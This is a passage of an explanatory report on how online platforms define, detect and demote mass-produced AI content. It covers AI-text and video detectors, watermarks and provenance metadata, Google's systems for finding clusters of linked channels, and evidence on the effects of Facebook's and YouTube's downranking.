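Even a limit on operators would not have helped the Linux security list, where many different people each reported the same few bugs. Rules against repetition also miss some cases. Software can easily find exact copies, but AI can produce a thousand variations on one song, and someone then has to decide how similar is too similar. That decision raises many of the same disagreements as judging quality.

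### Effect on other people

YouTube's disclosure rule applies to realistic content that "a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place, scene, or event". It exempts animation, obvious fantasy and the use of AI for production assistance. Gao and colleagues found six platforms whose disclosure rules depend on realism. Whether the rule covers content made with a given tool therefore depends on whether the result is likely to mislead, which seems right if deception is the concern. YouTube also places a more prominent label on videos about subjects such as health and elections, where a mistake could do viewers more harm.

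But deception is only one effect, and these rules test for it one video at a time. Li and Banks describe how slop gets past such rules because it is cute. Nobody mistakes a cartoonish cat in human clothes for reality, and a hashtag such as #cutecats breaks no rule. Yet users complained bitterly about feeds full of these videos, some of which also showed cruelty to animals.

A rule against crowding is hard to write. If a platform told people not to make good history videos harder to find, no uploader could tell whether they had complied, because one video has no noticeable effect. The platform could never prove that any one person had broken the rule, either. Some open-source projects regulate the burden that contributions put on reviewers, but there the person who bears the burden is easy to identify. For mass content, the effect is better used as the reason for a rule and the test of whether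 it worked, while the wording needs to refer to something that uploaders can observe and control.

### The case for leaving the content alone

Some people enjoy AI slop. Li and Banks collected posts from forums such as r/aifails, where you would expect complaints, and still coded 68 instances of enjoyment. Users called the videos funny, cute or educational, and one wrote of some AI-generated cats, "This is the AI slop that I want." These counts don't measure what share of all viewers enjoy it. Creators who combined AI with many hours of their own work also objected that the word "slop" ignored their effort.

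The comparison with kitsch is based on a 1939 essay by the critic Clement Greenberg, whose targets included the illustrator Norman Rockwell and the Tin Pan Alley songs now called the Great American Songbook. Kommers and colleagues answer the objection that AI slop is uniquely bad by saying that Greenberg thought the same about kitsch.

Their examples are selective, since most of the lowbrow songs of the 1930s are forgotten. The argument can still hold, because it depends only on critics being bad at predicting which work will last. It is a serious objection to quality rules and bans on AI, but a much weaker one to conduct rules. A limit of 20 pictures a day would not have restricted Rockwell, and viewers who like AI cats could still watch them.

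The claim that slop meets a demand needs similar care, because slop can be useful to the person who makes it and still leave everyone else worse off. Kommers and colleagues' examples of its uses include a dictator producing propaganda and employees turning out reports they don't believe in.

### Declining to promote is different from forbidding

Platforms usually answer these objections by pointing out that they have banned nothing. Under Snapchat's rule, people can still upload videos made entirely with AI, and their followers can still see them, according to The Next Web's *Snapchat will no longer recommend AI-generated videos on Spotlight*. Snap says its policy "is not about rejecting AI". Nobody has a right to be recommended. A feed has to put something first, so a platform that keeps recommending slop is also choosing what its users see.

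This is a good reply for someone who already has an audience. It is weaker for a newcomer with no followers on a service where people find videos mostly through recommendations. The newcomer can publish freely but may reach almost nobody, and so can't gain the followers who would make the exclusion bearable. The reply also doesn't fully answer the argument from kitsch, because a strange new genre becomes popular when people who aren't already fans come across it. If only existing fans can see AI videos, the platform will never learn whether a wider public would have liked them.

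Platforms may also be tempted to accept weaker evidence when the penalty is milder. Medium, a publishing site, excludes fully AI-generated articles from wider distribution instead of trying to find and remove them all. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a practical response to unreliable detection. This is sensible if mistakes do little harm, but a writer whose income depends on recommendations could lose most of it through an error they never hear about. A platform can therefore justify a somewhat less certain rule for declining to promote content than for removing it, but writers still need to know what the rule is.

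### One channel under five rules

A hypothetical channel posts 50 history videos a day, each written by a human and narrated by an AI voice. Whether this is a violation depends on which rule the platform has adopted. For this comparison, we treat each rule as applying to videos, whichever site it comes from.

| Basis | Rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Stack Overflow's ban on all AI use | Forbidden, because AI supplies the voice |
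| Origin | Snap's exclusion of wholly AI-generated videos | Probably eligible, because a person wrote the script |
| Quality | LinkedIn's test of perspective and substance | Depends on the script |
| Conduct | A hypothetical cap of 20 uploads a day | 30 videos over the limit |
| Effect | YouTube's disclosure rule | Allowed, but needs disclosure if AI pictures could pass for real footage |

The two origin rules give opposite answers, so deciding to regulate "AI content" settles very little until someone defines the term. "Human-written script" can also describe very different ways of working. If each video lasts ten minutes and the narrator reads 150 words a minute, the channel needs 75,000 words a day, about the length of a novel. That would take 25 writers who can each research and check 3,000 words a day. If the videos last one minute, three writers would be enough. Without enough writers,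 the person running the channel may be pasting in encyclopedia articles or reusing one script with the names of the kings changed.

A quality rule could tell these cases apart, but a reviewer would need more than eight hours to watch a day's output of ten-minute videos. None of the five rules covers the complaint of a Reddit user in Li and Banks's study, who said AI made it nearly impossible to find "decent content with ACTUAL history". That difficulty depends on how many similar channels there are and how often the platform recommends them.

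The most workable rule for this channel would probably use conduct to decide which channels to review and quality to decide whether to act against them. Posting more than 20 videos a day would prompt a review but would not itself be an offense. A reviewer could then watch ten random videos from the week's 350, which takes 100 minutes, and check whether the scripts are accurate and differ in more than names and dates. A well-staffed history publisher would pass this check, while a channel that recycles one template would fail. The operator could still avoid review by splitting the output among ten channels that each post five videos a day, unless the platform can tell that the same person runs them all.

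## Finding the content at scale

When an operator splits 50 videos a day among ten channels, the platform has to establish whether AI made the videos and whether one person runs the channels. It can examine each video for signs of AI, or check for a provenance signal, which is metadata or a hidden watermark recording that AI made the file. Or it can start with the accounts and look for groups that behave alike.

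Three error measures help compare these methods. Recall is the share of target items that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are targets. The false positive rate is the share of non-target items that the detector flags. On a platform with millions of posts, even a low false positive rate can mean many wrong accusations.

### Judging the single item

Detectors now recognize fully AI-written text very reliably. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models on one document at a time, with a simple prompt and no tools. Across 24 public datasets, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, the detector behind the LinkedIn figures. Among 9,687 human-written English texts, Carbon wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One co-author works for Pangram, but the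 results favor its new competitors at least as much.

Even with no errors in 9,687 texts, the true error rate could be about 0.03%, or 300 false accusations per million human posts. The models also disagreed with Pangram more often on recent writing. Among 1,000 news articles published after the models' release, they flagged between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram classified as human. Pangram may have missed some AI articles, so the real error rate could be lower, but a rate of 5% would mean 50,000 false accusations per million human posts.

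Vendors' claims are higher than some outside results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) quotes 99.98% accuracy for an earlier version of Pangram and 99.39% for GPTZero, another commercial detector. In *MELD* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, GPTZero caught 95.7% of AI texts when set to flag 1% of human texts, and 92.9% when the test included texts altered to evade detection. The open-source detector RADAR caught 43% on the harder test. These numbers don't necessarily conflict, because accuracy depends on the threshold and the texts tested.

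Text that mixes human and AI writing is harder to classify. Some of the datasets in Desai and colleagues' study count a human text as AI prose after any edit by a model, even one that changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies an AI label only after heavier editing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays from before ChatGPT, when applicants could hardly have used AI. GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label and accepted less confident verdicts. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) reports high false positive rates, even for Pangram, under some other definitions of AI text.

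Stack Overflow's ban covers answers that a person wrote and a chatbot reworded, the kind of text that detectors handle worst. A rule against only posts written entirely by AI would be easier to enforce fairly.

Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had come up with a text's ideas, as opposed to its wording. In an 860-document sample, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the ideas as human in 99% of the texts that a person had conceived and AI had written or polished. A site like LinkedIn could use such a test to spare members who only want help with their English, though it would not show whether their ideas were good.

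Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In the study, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words each. Checking a million posts of that length a day would cost $27,000 daily at list price, compared with $376,000 for Pangram.

Video detection is far weaker, at least for realistic footage. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 1,830 real clips of events such as wars and disasters. They gave the first frame of each clip to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. They then set seven specialized detectors to flag 5% of the real clips. On average, the detectors caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, compared with the 5% that flagging clips at random would have caught.

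Suppose 21% of the videos in a feed are AI-made, as in Kapwing's YouTube test. With the best of those recall figures, about 28% of the flagged videos would be AI-made. With the worst, only 13% would be, which is lower than the 21% the platform would get on average by picking videos at random.

General-purpose models and people did somewhat better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest general model tested, averaged about 63% accuracy across real and fake clips, compared with 50% for guessing. Human reviewers recognized 69% of the fakes from open-source generators but only 53% of those from commercial ones. When Liang and colleagues simulated what happens to clips as they spread through social media, the share of fakes caught by models trained specifically to detect AI video fell from 46% to 1.4%.

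The test was deliberately hard, using silent clips that lasted only seconds and began with a genuine image. A cartoon cat or a slideshow with a synthetic voice is probably much easier to recognize, so these results shouldn't be read as error rates for AI slop. But they suggest that a platform can't rely on how a video looks when the concern is realism. Some detectors may also rely on watermarks left by the generators. In *RobustSora* (2025), all ten models tested became 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate on AI videos after the researchers erased the watermarks.

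### Reading provenance signals

Provenance signals reduce the guesswork because the AI provider marks the file when its model makes it. The main standard for metadata comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the standard works. The tool that makes an image attaches a manifest, which records the file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. The tool ties the manifest to that file and adds a digital signature, backed by a certificate that identifies the signer. Compatible software can then check who signed the manifest and whether anyone has changed it since.

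A valid manifest shows where the signer says a file came from. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), points out that a manifest doesn't show that the content is true. The check for changes to the file is also incomplete, because the standard lets a signer exclude some parts of the file, and changes to those parts go undetected (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026).

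The metadata is easily lost. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and converting the format or uploading the file to a platform often removes it too. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes in detail Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark, which uses two neural networks. After a model generates an image, an encoder changes the pixels slightly, in a pattern that people can't see. A decoder can later detect the pattern and read a short hidden message, even if someone has compressed or cropped the image.

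The decoder can still flag unmarked images and miss marked ones. For their published comparison, Gowal and colleagues set each system to flag 0.1% of unmarked images, or 1,000 in every million. They write that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the main attacks difficult and expensive.

By May 2026, SynthID had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. OpenAI began adding it to images that month, alongside C2PA metadata. Metadata can carry more detail, while a watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). OpenAI extended the watermark to audio in July.

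A text watermark works through the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could equally well be "overcast" or "grey". A model normally makes such choices using a random number, but with the watermark it uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. The text looks the same to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the whole series of choices matches the key.

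A watermark can be detected only if the model chose enough of the words freely to reveal a pattern. Detection works poorly on short passages, facts with only one correct wording, and most computer code. If Claude corrects only the punctuation in someone's restaurant review, it may make too few changes for a watermark to be detected. If it translates the review, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a watermark even though the experience and opinion are entirely the diner's. A watermark is therefore evidence that AI processed a text, but not that AI invented its content.

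Each key also detects only one provider's output. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, detection of Claude's text watermark was in private preview as of December 2026. Eligible organizations included regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, as well as selected businesses that need to check their own Claude output. Social platforms were not among the examples, so a site like LinkedIn may not yet be able to search its posts for the watermark.

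The European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2, 2026, with a transition period for older models, so marks should become more common. But people can run open models that add no watermark, and a missing mark will still be hard to interpret. OpenAI's verification tool gives no verdict when it finds no mark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a platform could treat missing metadata as suspicious only if ordinary photographs and recordings had it too. Until then, such a policy would cast suspicion on anyone with an older camera.

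Combining signals helps only partly. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, an October 2026 benchmark, tested openly available watermarks together with fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file and compared with a database of known files. At least one of the two methods worked on 69% of altered image copies. One family of watermark detectors also reported a watermark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. The paper recommends checking for the specific message that the watermark should contain.

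Microsoft's team modeled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 gave high-confidence results, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Young and colleagues also warn of attacks that make real content look synthetic. If a platform demoted everything with an AI mark, someone could copy a rival's photograph, add a mark and use the copy to cast doubt on the original.

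Penalties would also encourage people to avoid watermarks. Someone who openly runs an AI podcast has no reason to remove a watermark, or switch to a model that doesn't add one, until the mark reduces the show's audience or income. A signal that detects most AI content today may therefore detect much less of it after a platform starts acting on it.

### Finding accounts that belong together

Watermarks don't show who runs a group of channels. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Mathur, Liu and colleagues) describes a Google system designed to find out, the Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS). It is meant to detect groups that post huge numbers of slightly different AI videos, each mild enough to "stay below violation thresholds". Some of these groups lead viewers to scams elsewhere.

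First, an account-relatedness detector looks for channels that the same person or script probably controls. Its signals include the timing of activity and patterns in how software connects to the service, but Google keeps the details secret. A separate content classifier scores videos for signs of AI production, such as similar scripts or recurring visual features. A group of channels becomes a candidate for removal only if the channels appear to be linked and post similar content that the classifier has tagged as synthetic.

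A language model then assesses the candidates in two stages. The first stage condenses the video frames, sound and transcripts into a short written summary, and also takes account of how fast a channel uploads and how soon it began uploading. The second stage uses the summaries to score the channel as a whole, which takes much less computation than running a large model on every video. Engineers adapt the second-stage model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, so they can update it quickly when a new video generator appears.

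The system uses two thresholds to decide what to do with each channel's score. A channel with a very high score faces automatic enforcement, a clearly acceptable one gets no further review, and people review the unclear cases. The system targets clusters in which a certain percentage of the channels show synthetic patterns, but Mathur and colleagues don't give the percentage. If the system removes the whole cluster once it reaches that level, it could remove a channel with no AI content.

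The published test results cover three types of content.

| Type of content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Violation | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approval | 93% | 95% |
| AI-generated sexual content or slop | Violation | 95% | 68% |
| AI-generated sexual content or slop | Approval | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore (child safety) | Approval | 72% | 95% |

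For sexual content, the system automatically catches about two-thirds of violations. The rest go to human reviewers or are missed. The weakest result is for gore, where 28% of the channels the system approved should not have passed. Google set the thresholds for violations high to protect people who use AI legitimately, and reports a precision of 92% to 95% at those thresholds. It had little data on the newest video generators, such as Sora and Kling, so the results may not hold for them.

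Most of these categories involve sex, violence or scams, which platforms often restrict already. The synthetic-voice stories are closer to harm that policies allow, although the example is "racy stories". The table is therefore little evidence of how well the system would distinguish a dull but harmless history channel from a good one.

### How many removals were wrong?

The abstract on Google's publication page, which lists the paper under Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), reports that the system removed 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months. The full paper hosted by Google leaves out these counts. The abstract says the system is in use at "a major Online Video Platform", which neither version names. YouTube is the obvious guess because Google owns it.

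If the precision of 92% to 95% held for all 130,000 removals, between 6,500 and 10,400 channels would have been removed by mistake. Mathur and colleagues also report an overturn rate below 1%, but they don't define it. It implies fewer than 1,300 reversals if it is the share of all removals that were overturned, and fewer still if it is the share of appeals that succeeded.

The cluster requirement could explain some of the gap. The precision figures describe the content classifier, but a removal also requires evidence that the accounts are linked. Suppose the classifier has a 5% chance of being wrong about each of two linked channels. If the errors were independent, it would be wrong about both 0.25% of the time. The errors are probably correlated, though, because a hobbyist who uses the same AI voice on two channels could be misjudged on both for the same reason.

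The clusters were also surprisingly small, averaging 2.6 channels. If every cluster had at least two, at least 20,000 of the 50,000 clusters were pairs. Some of these may have been parts of larger operations that the system failed to connect. But an ordinary person with a second channel would also form a pair, so the requirement protects people who experiment on a single channel much better than people who have two.

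Human review may have prevented other mistakes, but only in unclear cases, because channels with very high scores bypass it. There also seems to have been little review. Liu and colleagues say that automation saved about 83 hours and cut human reviews by half. If that covers the whole six months, the remaining 83 hours come to a little over two seconds per removed channel, which is too little time for people to have looked closely at most of them.

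The other explanation is that many owners never appealed. If 6,500 removals were wrong and 1,300 were reversed, one in five of the affected owners got their channel back, or one in eight if 10,400 were wrong. Some owners might have abandoned their channels and not noticed the removal, and others might not have thought an appeal was worth the trouble. An overturn rate includes only the mistakes that someone contested and the platform admitted, so it is a lower limit on the error rate.

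The published figures can't show how much each explanation contributed. Google could find out by having people re-examine 1,000 randomly chosen removals without knowing the system's decisions. They would find about 10 mistakes if the error rate were 1%, and 50 to 80 if it were the rate implied by the classifier's precision.

### Breaches of the "spirit" of a policy

Google has also described a companion system, the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE), which investigates suspicious clusters in more depth. One reason for it is that signals of coordination "often have recall gaps" (Jalali, Wang and colleagues, *The Synthetic Gap*, 2026). Related accounts may also post videos too different for software to match as copies.

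SAFE divides the work of a human investigator among several AI agents, according to Mathur, Zhao and colleagues in the full paper. One agent maps the connections between channels. A second examines the channels' behavior and might report that they all use the same operating system version and upload within the same five seconds. A third examines their content. A root agent assigns the work, checks the results and decides whether the cluster is a coordinated attack or ordinary activity.

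The content agent uses two models. One is trained on specific violations and detects content that existing rules forbid. The other is given a few examples and looks for content that breaks the "spirit" of a policy but evades the usual classifiers. This second search is closely related to within-policy harm because it may find videos that no written rule covers.

That makes SAFE potentially useful but also risky. The agent can report policy gaps for further review, which would help the people who write the rules. But if the platform removes channels on the same basis, their owners will have broken a rule they could not have read. The planned accuracy measure doesn't solve this problem because, like LinkedIn's 94%, it shows only how often the system agrees with people. Mathur and colleagues list the measures they will use but give no results, and no figure supports the claim that SAFE speeds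 up investigations.

### Many people, each posting a little

Clustering is most useful when a few operators produce most of the content, but it can't catch thousands of unconnected people who each post a little. If 20,000 people each upload one AI history video a week, they publish about as many videos as 57 channels that each post 50 a day. But they have different devices, addresses and habits, and none of them uploads at a suspicious speed. The duplicate bug reports sent to the Linux security list came from this kind of crowd.

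Relaxing the definition of a cluster would be dangerous because people who use the same popular video app may produce similar scripts, voices and images without knowing one another. Mathur and colleagues already describe some clusters as accounts "likely utilizing the same generative API or script". If the definition required less other evidence, unrelated customers of one AI provider could be mistaken for conspirators.

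Provenance signals and detectors that check individual videos can still identify some of the crowd's videos as AI-made. A platform has no network to shut down, but it can use these methods to estimate the crowd's total output and decide how many such videos to recommend.

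## Reducing distribution

When thousands of unconnected people each post a few AI-made videos, a platform can leave the videos online but recommend fewer of them. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, calls this reduction, and companies also call it demotion or downranking. For years, platforms have commonly used it on borderline content, which they judge close to breaking their rules or otherwise undesirable but do not remove. Snapchat and LinkedIn now use it against AI-made posts, but most of the evidence about its effects comes from earlier attempts to limit misinformation.

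### How a ranking system demotes an item

YouTube has too many videos to rank them all whenever someone opens the app, so its system works in two steps. The first, candidate generation, quickly picks a few hundred videos that might suit the viewer, based on what they have watched and what is popular. The second, ranking, scores those videos and puts them in order. Most of the signals used in scoring, such as being recent or popular with similar viewers, raise a video's score. Gillespie explains that reduction adds a signal that lowers it.

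The signal to reduce a video's distribution usually comes from a classifier, which estimates whether the video belongs to the unwanted category. If the platform uses the estimate to exclude a video from the candidates, the feed will never show it. If the platform only lowers the video's score, its position depends on the scores of the other videos. For example, a system might predict one viewer's interest in three videos as 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, then cut the first score by 30% because the classifier has flagged that video as slop. Its score falls to 0.42 and it drops to last place. For a viewer who loves such videos, the same video might start at 0.90 and fall to 0.63, which would still put it first if the other two scores were unchanged.

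A lower rank mainly affects people who were only mildly interested, while exclusion affects viewers regardless of their interest. The platform can also apply either measure only to some viewers, such as children or people in one country.

Facebook seems to use the same classifiers for removal and reduction. It removes posts with very high scores and demotes those that score a little lower. But a middling score can mean either that a post is mildly objectionable or that the classifier couldn't determine whether it is a serious violation, and Facebook has demoted posts for both reasons. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), it also downranks posts that its AI flags as possible violations until a person can review them, so a post may lose its audience even if it didn't come close to breaking a rule.

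### Four borderline-content regimes

The best-known argument for reducing distribution comes from a November 2018 note by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive (copy in the files of the Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). He wrote that Facebook's research suggested people engage more with a post as it gets closer to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The pattern also appeared in revealing photos and in offensive posts that fell short of hate speech. He thought banning more content would not solve the problem, because engagement would then rise near the new line. Facebook instead trained classifiers to find borderline posts and showed those posts to fewer people, so that creators would have less reason to approach the line.

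The note illustrated this pattern with graphs but gave no data. Gillespie points out that the graphs only look mathematical, and doubts the theory of taste behind them. Even if Zuckerberg was right, his argument has little to do with slop such as AI cat videos, which don't attract viewers by nearly breaking a rule. Their makers can profit because the videos cost so little to produce. To change that incentive, a platform would have to cut views until even a video that costs a few cents is unprofitable.

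Another part of Facebook's policy fits slop better. Its published list of demoted content also includes clickbait, contest giveaways and unoriginal posts, which people may dislike without thinking they should be banned.

In January 2019, YouTube said it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting a fake miracle cure or claiming that the earth is flat. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content. Unlike Facebook, it built a separate classifier for the purpose. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* describes how up to nine outside evaluators gave an opinion on each video in a sample, using public guidelines, with doctors assessing claims about medical treatments. YouTube then trained models on the consensus and used them to review hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day.

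Gillespie adds that the evaluators could look up a video's claims online and used the same manual as the people who rate Google's search results. This approach works best when a video makes claims that evaluators can look up. Nine people could also rate an AI-generated video of a cat, but an online search would not help them decide whether it was worth watching.

Reddit can quarantine a whole community, or subreddit. Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, describes this as more open than Facebook's and YouTube's policies, because anyone who visits first sees a warning page and has to choose to continue. At the time, TikTok disclosed in its guidelines only that it might limit the reach of spam, videos under review and videos that could upset a general audience. It now publishes standards that videos must meet to be eligible for its For You feed, as the political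 philosopher Jeffrey Howard explains in *Remove or Reduce?*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics.

| Platform | What it assesses | Grounds for reduction | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Posts, and sources that repeatedly share misinformation | Closeness to a ban, false claims or low quality | Lower rank in the feed |
| YouTube | Videos | Closeness to a ban, or harmful misinformation | Fewer recommendations, though subscribers and people who search may still see the video |
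| Reddit | Communities | People might come across the content by accident or without context | Warning page, no revenue, and no place in search results or on non-subscribers' front pages |
| TikTok | Videos | Failure to meet the feed's eligibility standards | No recommendation in the For You feed |

### What Meta and YouTube have withdrawn

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's parent company, would stop using fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users. In *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*, Hendrix (2025) quotes his complaint of "too many mistakes and too much censorship". Meta had demoted posts based on fact-checkers' verdicts, but it does not do so based on users' notes. Howard says that Meta therefore no longer demotes fact-checked misinformation in the United States, although its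 policy still provides for demotion elsewhere.

YouTube had extended its reduction policy to every market by March 2021. YouTube says on its policy page that it aims to keep borderline videos below 0.5% of views that come from recommendations to non-subscribers. In September 2025 Google said it planned to restore creators whom YouTube had banned under past rules on political speech, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google vows to restore YouTube content creators banned over political speech* (2025). The plan did not concern recommendations.

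Meta and YouTube have meanwhile expanded their efforts to reduce the distribution of copied content. Meta updated its guidelines for demoting unoriginal content in March 2026. On October 1, YouTube began to favor original videos in its Shorts feed and give less distribution to channels that mostly re-upload other people's work, according to *2026 YouTube Algorithm Updates* (2026), a guide from AIR Media-Tech, a company that works with YouTube channels. Platforms probably find it easier to defend a decision that a video is a copy than a decision that a political claim is false. But rules against copying don't reduce the distribution of slop that is original.

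### YouTube's 70% fall

In late 2019, YouTube reported a 70% drop in average US watch time of borderline content and harmful misinformation recommended from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. The company compared a 28-day average from September and October with the level in January, when it began to act. It made more than 30 changes in between.

The 70% cut applies to one route by which people reach the videos. People can also reach them through subscriptions, searches and links from other websites. If the affected route carries 40% of a category's watch time, the cut lowers the total by 28% (0.4 × 0.7). If viewers then make up a quarter of the lost watch time through other routes, the total falls by only 21%. But if the affected route carries 80% of watch time and nobody looks elsewhere, the total falls by 56%.

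YouTube didn't publish the share of borderline videos' watch time that came from recommendations to non-subscribers. Recommendations of all kinds accounted for 70% of all watch time on the site in 2016, according to a *Wired* report that Gillespie quotes. If recommendations to non-subscribers accounted for the same share of borderline videos' watch time, the total watch time for those videos would have fallen by 49%. The actual figure was probably lower, because some of the recommendations in the 70% must have gone to subscribers.

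YouTube also had no comparison group, and interest in a conspiracy theory can fade within nine months on its own. The company made major changes to its hate speech and harassment policies in 2019, so it may have removed some borderline videos.

Outsiders can hardly check the figure either, as Gillespie notes, because the category consists of whatever YouTube identifies as borderline. If the company measured the fall with the same classifier it used to demote videos, it would have missed any borderline videos the classifier failed to recognize. If the classifier recognized videos with 60% of the borderline watch time, and the other videos kept their audience, the actual fall on that route would be only 42%.

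Even before the change, borderline content made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched on YouTube. The company said people spent more time on meditation videos than on borderline content. A typical viewer would therefore have noticed little difference, and any benefit went mainly to the few who had been seeing a lot of it.

### Facebook's repeat offenders

A Facebook employee told a journalist that an account with two strikes for misinformation in 90 days became a "repeat offender" and could lose distribution. In *Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites*, Vincent, Théro and Shabayek (2022) studied this policy from outside the company. They looked for its effect on likes, shares and comments because they had no access to view counts.

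The researchers first identified affected Facebook groups by searching for public posts in which a group's administrator shared Facebook's notice that the group's distribution was reduced. Engagement per post in these groups fell by a median of 16% from the 30 days before the notice to the 30 days after. The researchers also used a fact-checking database to find 138 groups that had shared at least two false links within 90 days. When these groups met the definition of a repeat offender, their engagement per post was a median of 31% lower than at other times.

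The effect on websites was larger. Facebook can demote every post that links to a particular site, and engagement per article fell by a median of 41% among 275 sites in one database and 47% among 168 sites in another. The researchers think they probably underestimated the effect because they couldn't see all of the fact-checks that Facebook used, so some of the periods they treated as normal may have included demotion. The estimates could also be too high, because a group may receive a strike just after an unusually popular false post, when engagement would probably have dropped anyway.

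The policy did not seem to change what the groups posted. Among 81 groups that had shared the notice, the median number of posts fell from 14.4 to 11.9 a day, which could be due to chance. About 10% of their links led to unreliable websites before and after. Administrators could avoid the penalty by deleting the false post, as Facebook explained in its notice.

The groups' total daily engagement showed no trend during 2021. Total engagement with the websites' articles eventually fell on Facebook, but it followed the same pattern on Twitter, which had no partnership with fact-checkers, so Vincent and colleagues could not conclude that demotion had reduced the total in the long run. A platform that reports only the loss per post could therefore claim success while people saw as much of the material as before.

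### The months when demotion failed

A fault at Facebook tested the effect of increasing distribution. In October 2021, its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. According to an internal report obtained by The Verge, the system had been distributing posts by repeat offenders instead of suppressing them, and views of those posts had risen by as much as 30% worldwide. Facebook had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The surge subsided and returned several times until engineers fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

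If demotion was fully off at the peak and nothing else had changed, the 30% rise in views implies that demotion had been cutting views by 23% (1 − 1/1.3), which lies between the two estimates for groups. The estimates for websites imply a larger jump, since a source that had lost 41% to 47% of its views should gain 69% to 89% when the penalty ends.

The fault may have only partly disabled demotion, which would explain the difference. Meta's spokesperson described "inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions" and called the increases small and temporary. Views and engagement also measure different things. According to the report, the fault exposed as much as half of all News Feed views to possible risks, but this doesn't mean that half of what people saw was harmful.

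Facebook still needed about five months to fix the problem, and the public learned of it from a leak. Sahar Massachi, a former member of Facebook's civic integrity team, told The Verge that faults are inevitable in such a large system but asked, "How would we even know?" If Facebook had mistakenly deleted millions of posts, the users who posted them would have noticed the same day.

### Facebook's results for original videos

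The closest thing to a measured result of reducing the distribution of mass-produced content comes from Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (March 2026). It reports that views of original Reels, Facebook's short videos, and time spent watching them both "approximately doubled" between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. Meta attributes the growth to giving original videos more reach and unoriginal ones less.

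But Meta doesn't say what happened to views of unoriginal Reels. If original Reels received 60% of views in 2024 and views of all Reels then doubled, the original share would still be 60%, and views of unoriginal Reels would also have doubled. If only views of original Reels doubled, their share would have risen to 75%. Meta's statement is consistent with both cases. To show that reducing distribution worked, the company would need to publish the share of views that went to unoriginal Reels in each period.

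The rule also doesn't target AI content. Meta treats a video as original if the page's owner "filmed or produced" it, and Tubefilter's *In the midst of Slopageddon* notes that "produced" leaves room for AI. Someone who generates 50 new cat videos a day may therefore count as an original creator and benefit from the policy, while someone who only reacts to another person's video with facial expressions counts as unoriginal. Meta wrote these clearer definitions after the period it measured, so the doubling can't show how well they work.

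There is even less evidence on AI content itself. The only evidence is LinkedIn's doubtful figure of 40% less slop and the low number of plays that AI songs get on Deezer. Deezer hasn't published a comparison with similar songs that it kept in its recommendations.

### A penalty that leaves no trace

Demotion is harder to notice than removal, which leaves evidence such as a missing video or a notice in place of a post. A demoted post looks the same as before but reaches fewer people. Gillespie argues that the post's author can't even work out how many people would otherwise have seen it, because there is no "normal" reach. Each post's audience depends on who happens to see it early, what else is competing for attention and what is in the news that day. Early losses also compound, since people who never see a post can't share it.

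Authors have to guess whether a platform has reduced the reach of their posts, and many suspect "shadowbanning". On early message boards, the word meant that a moderator had hidden someone's posts from everyone except the person who wrote them. It now covers almost any unexplained loss of audience. In the United States, complaints come from Republicans as well as from LGBTQ+ advocates, Black Lives Matter supporters and pro-Palestinian activists, according to *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025). Gillespie worries that the word helps companies avoid criticism, because a platform that only lowers a post's rank can truthfully deny that it shadowbans anyone.

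Reduction can be much more common than removal. In July 2021 Facebook said that since the start of the pandemic it had removed more than 18 million items of COVID-19 misinformation, and had labeled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million others, about nine times as many.

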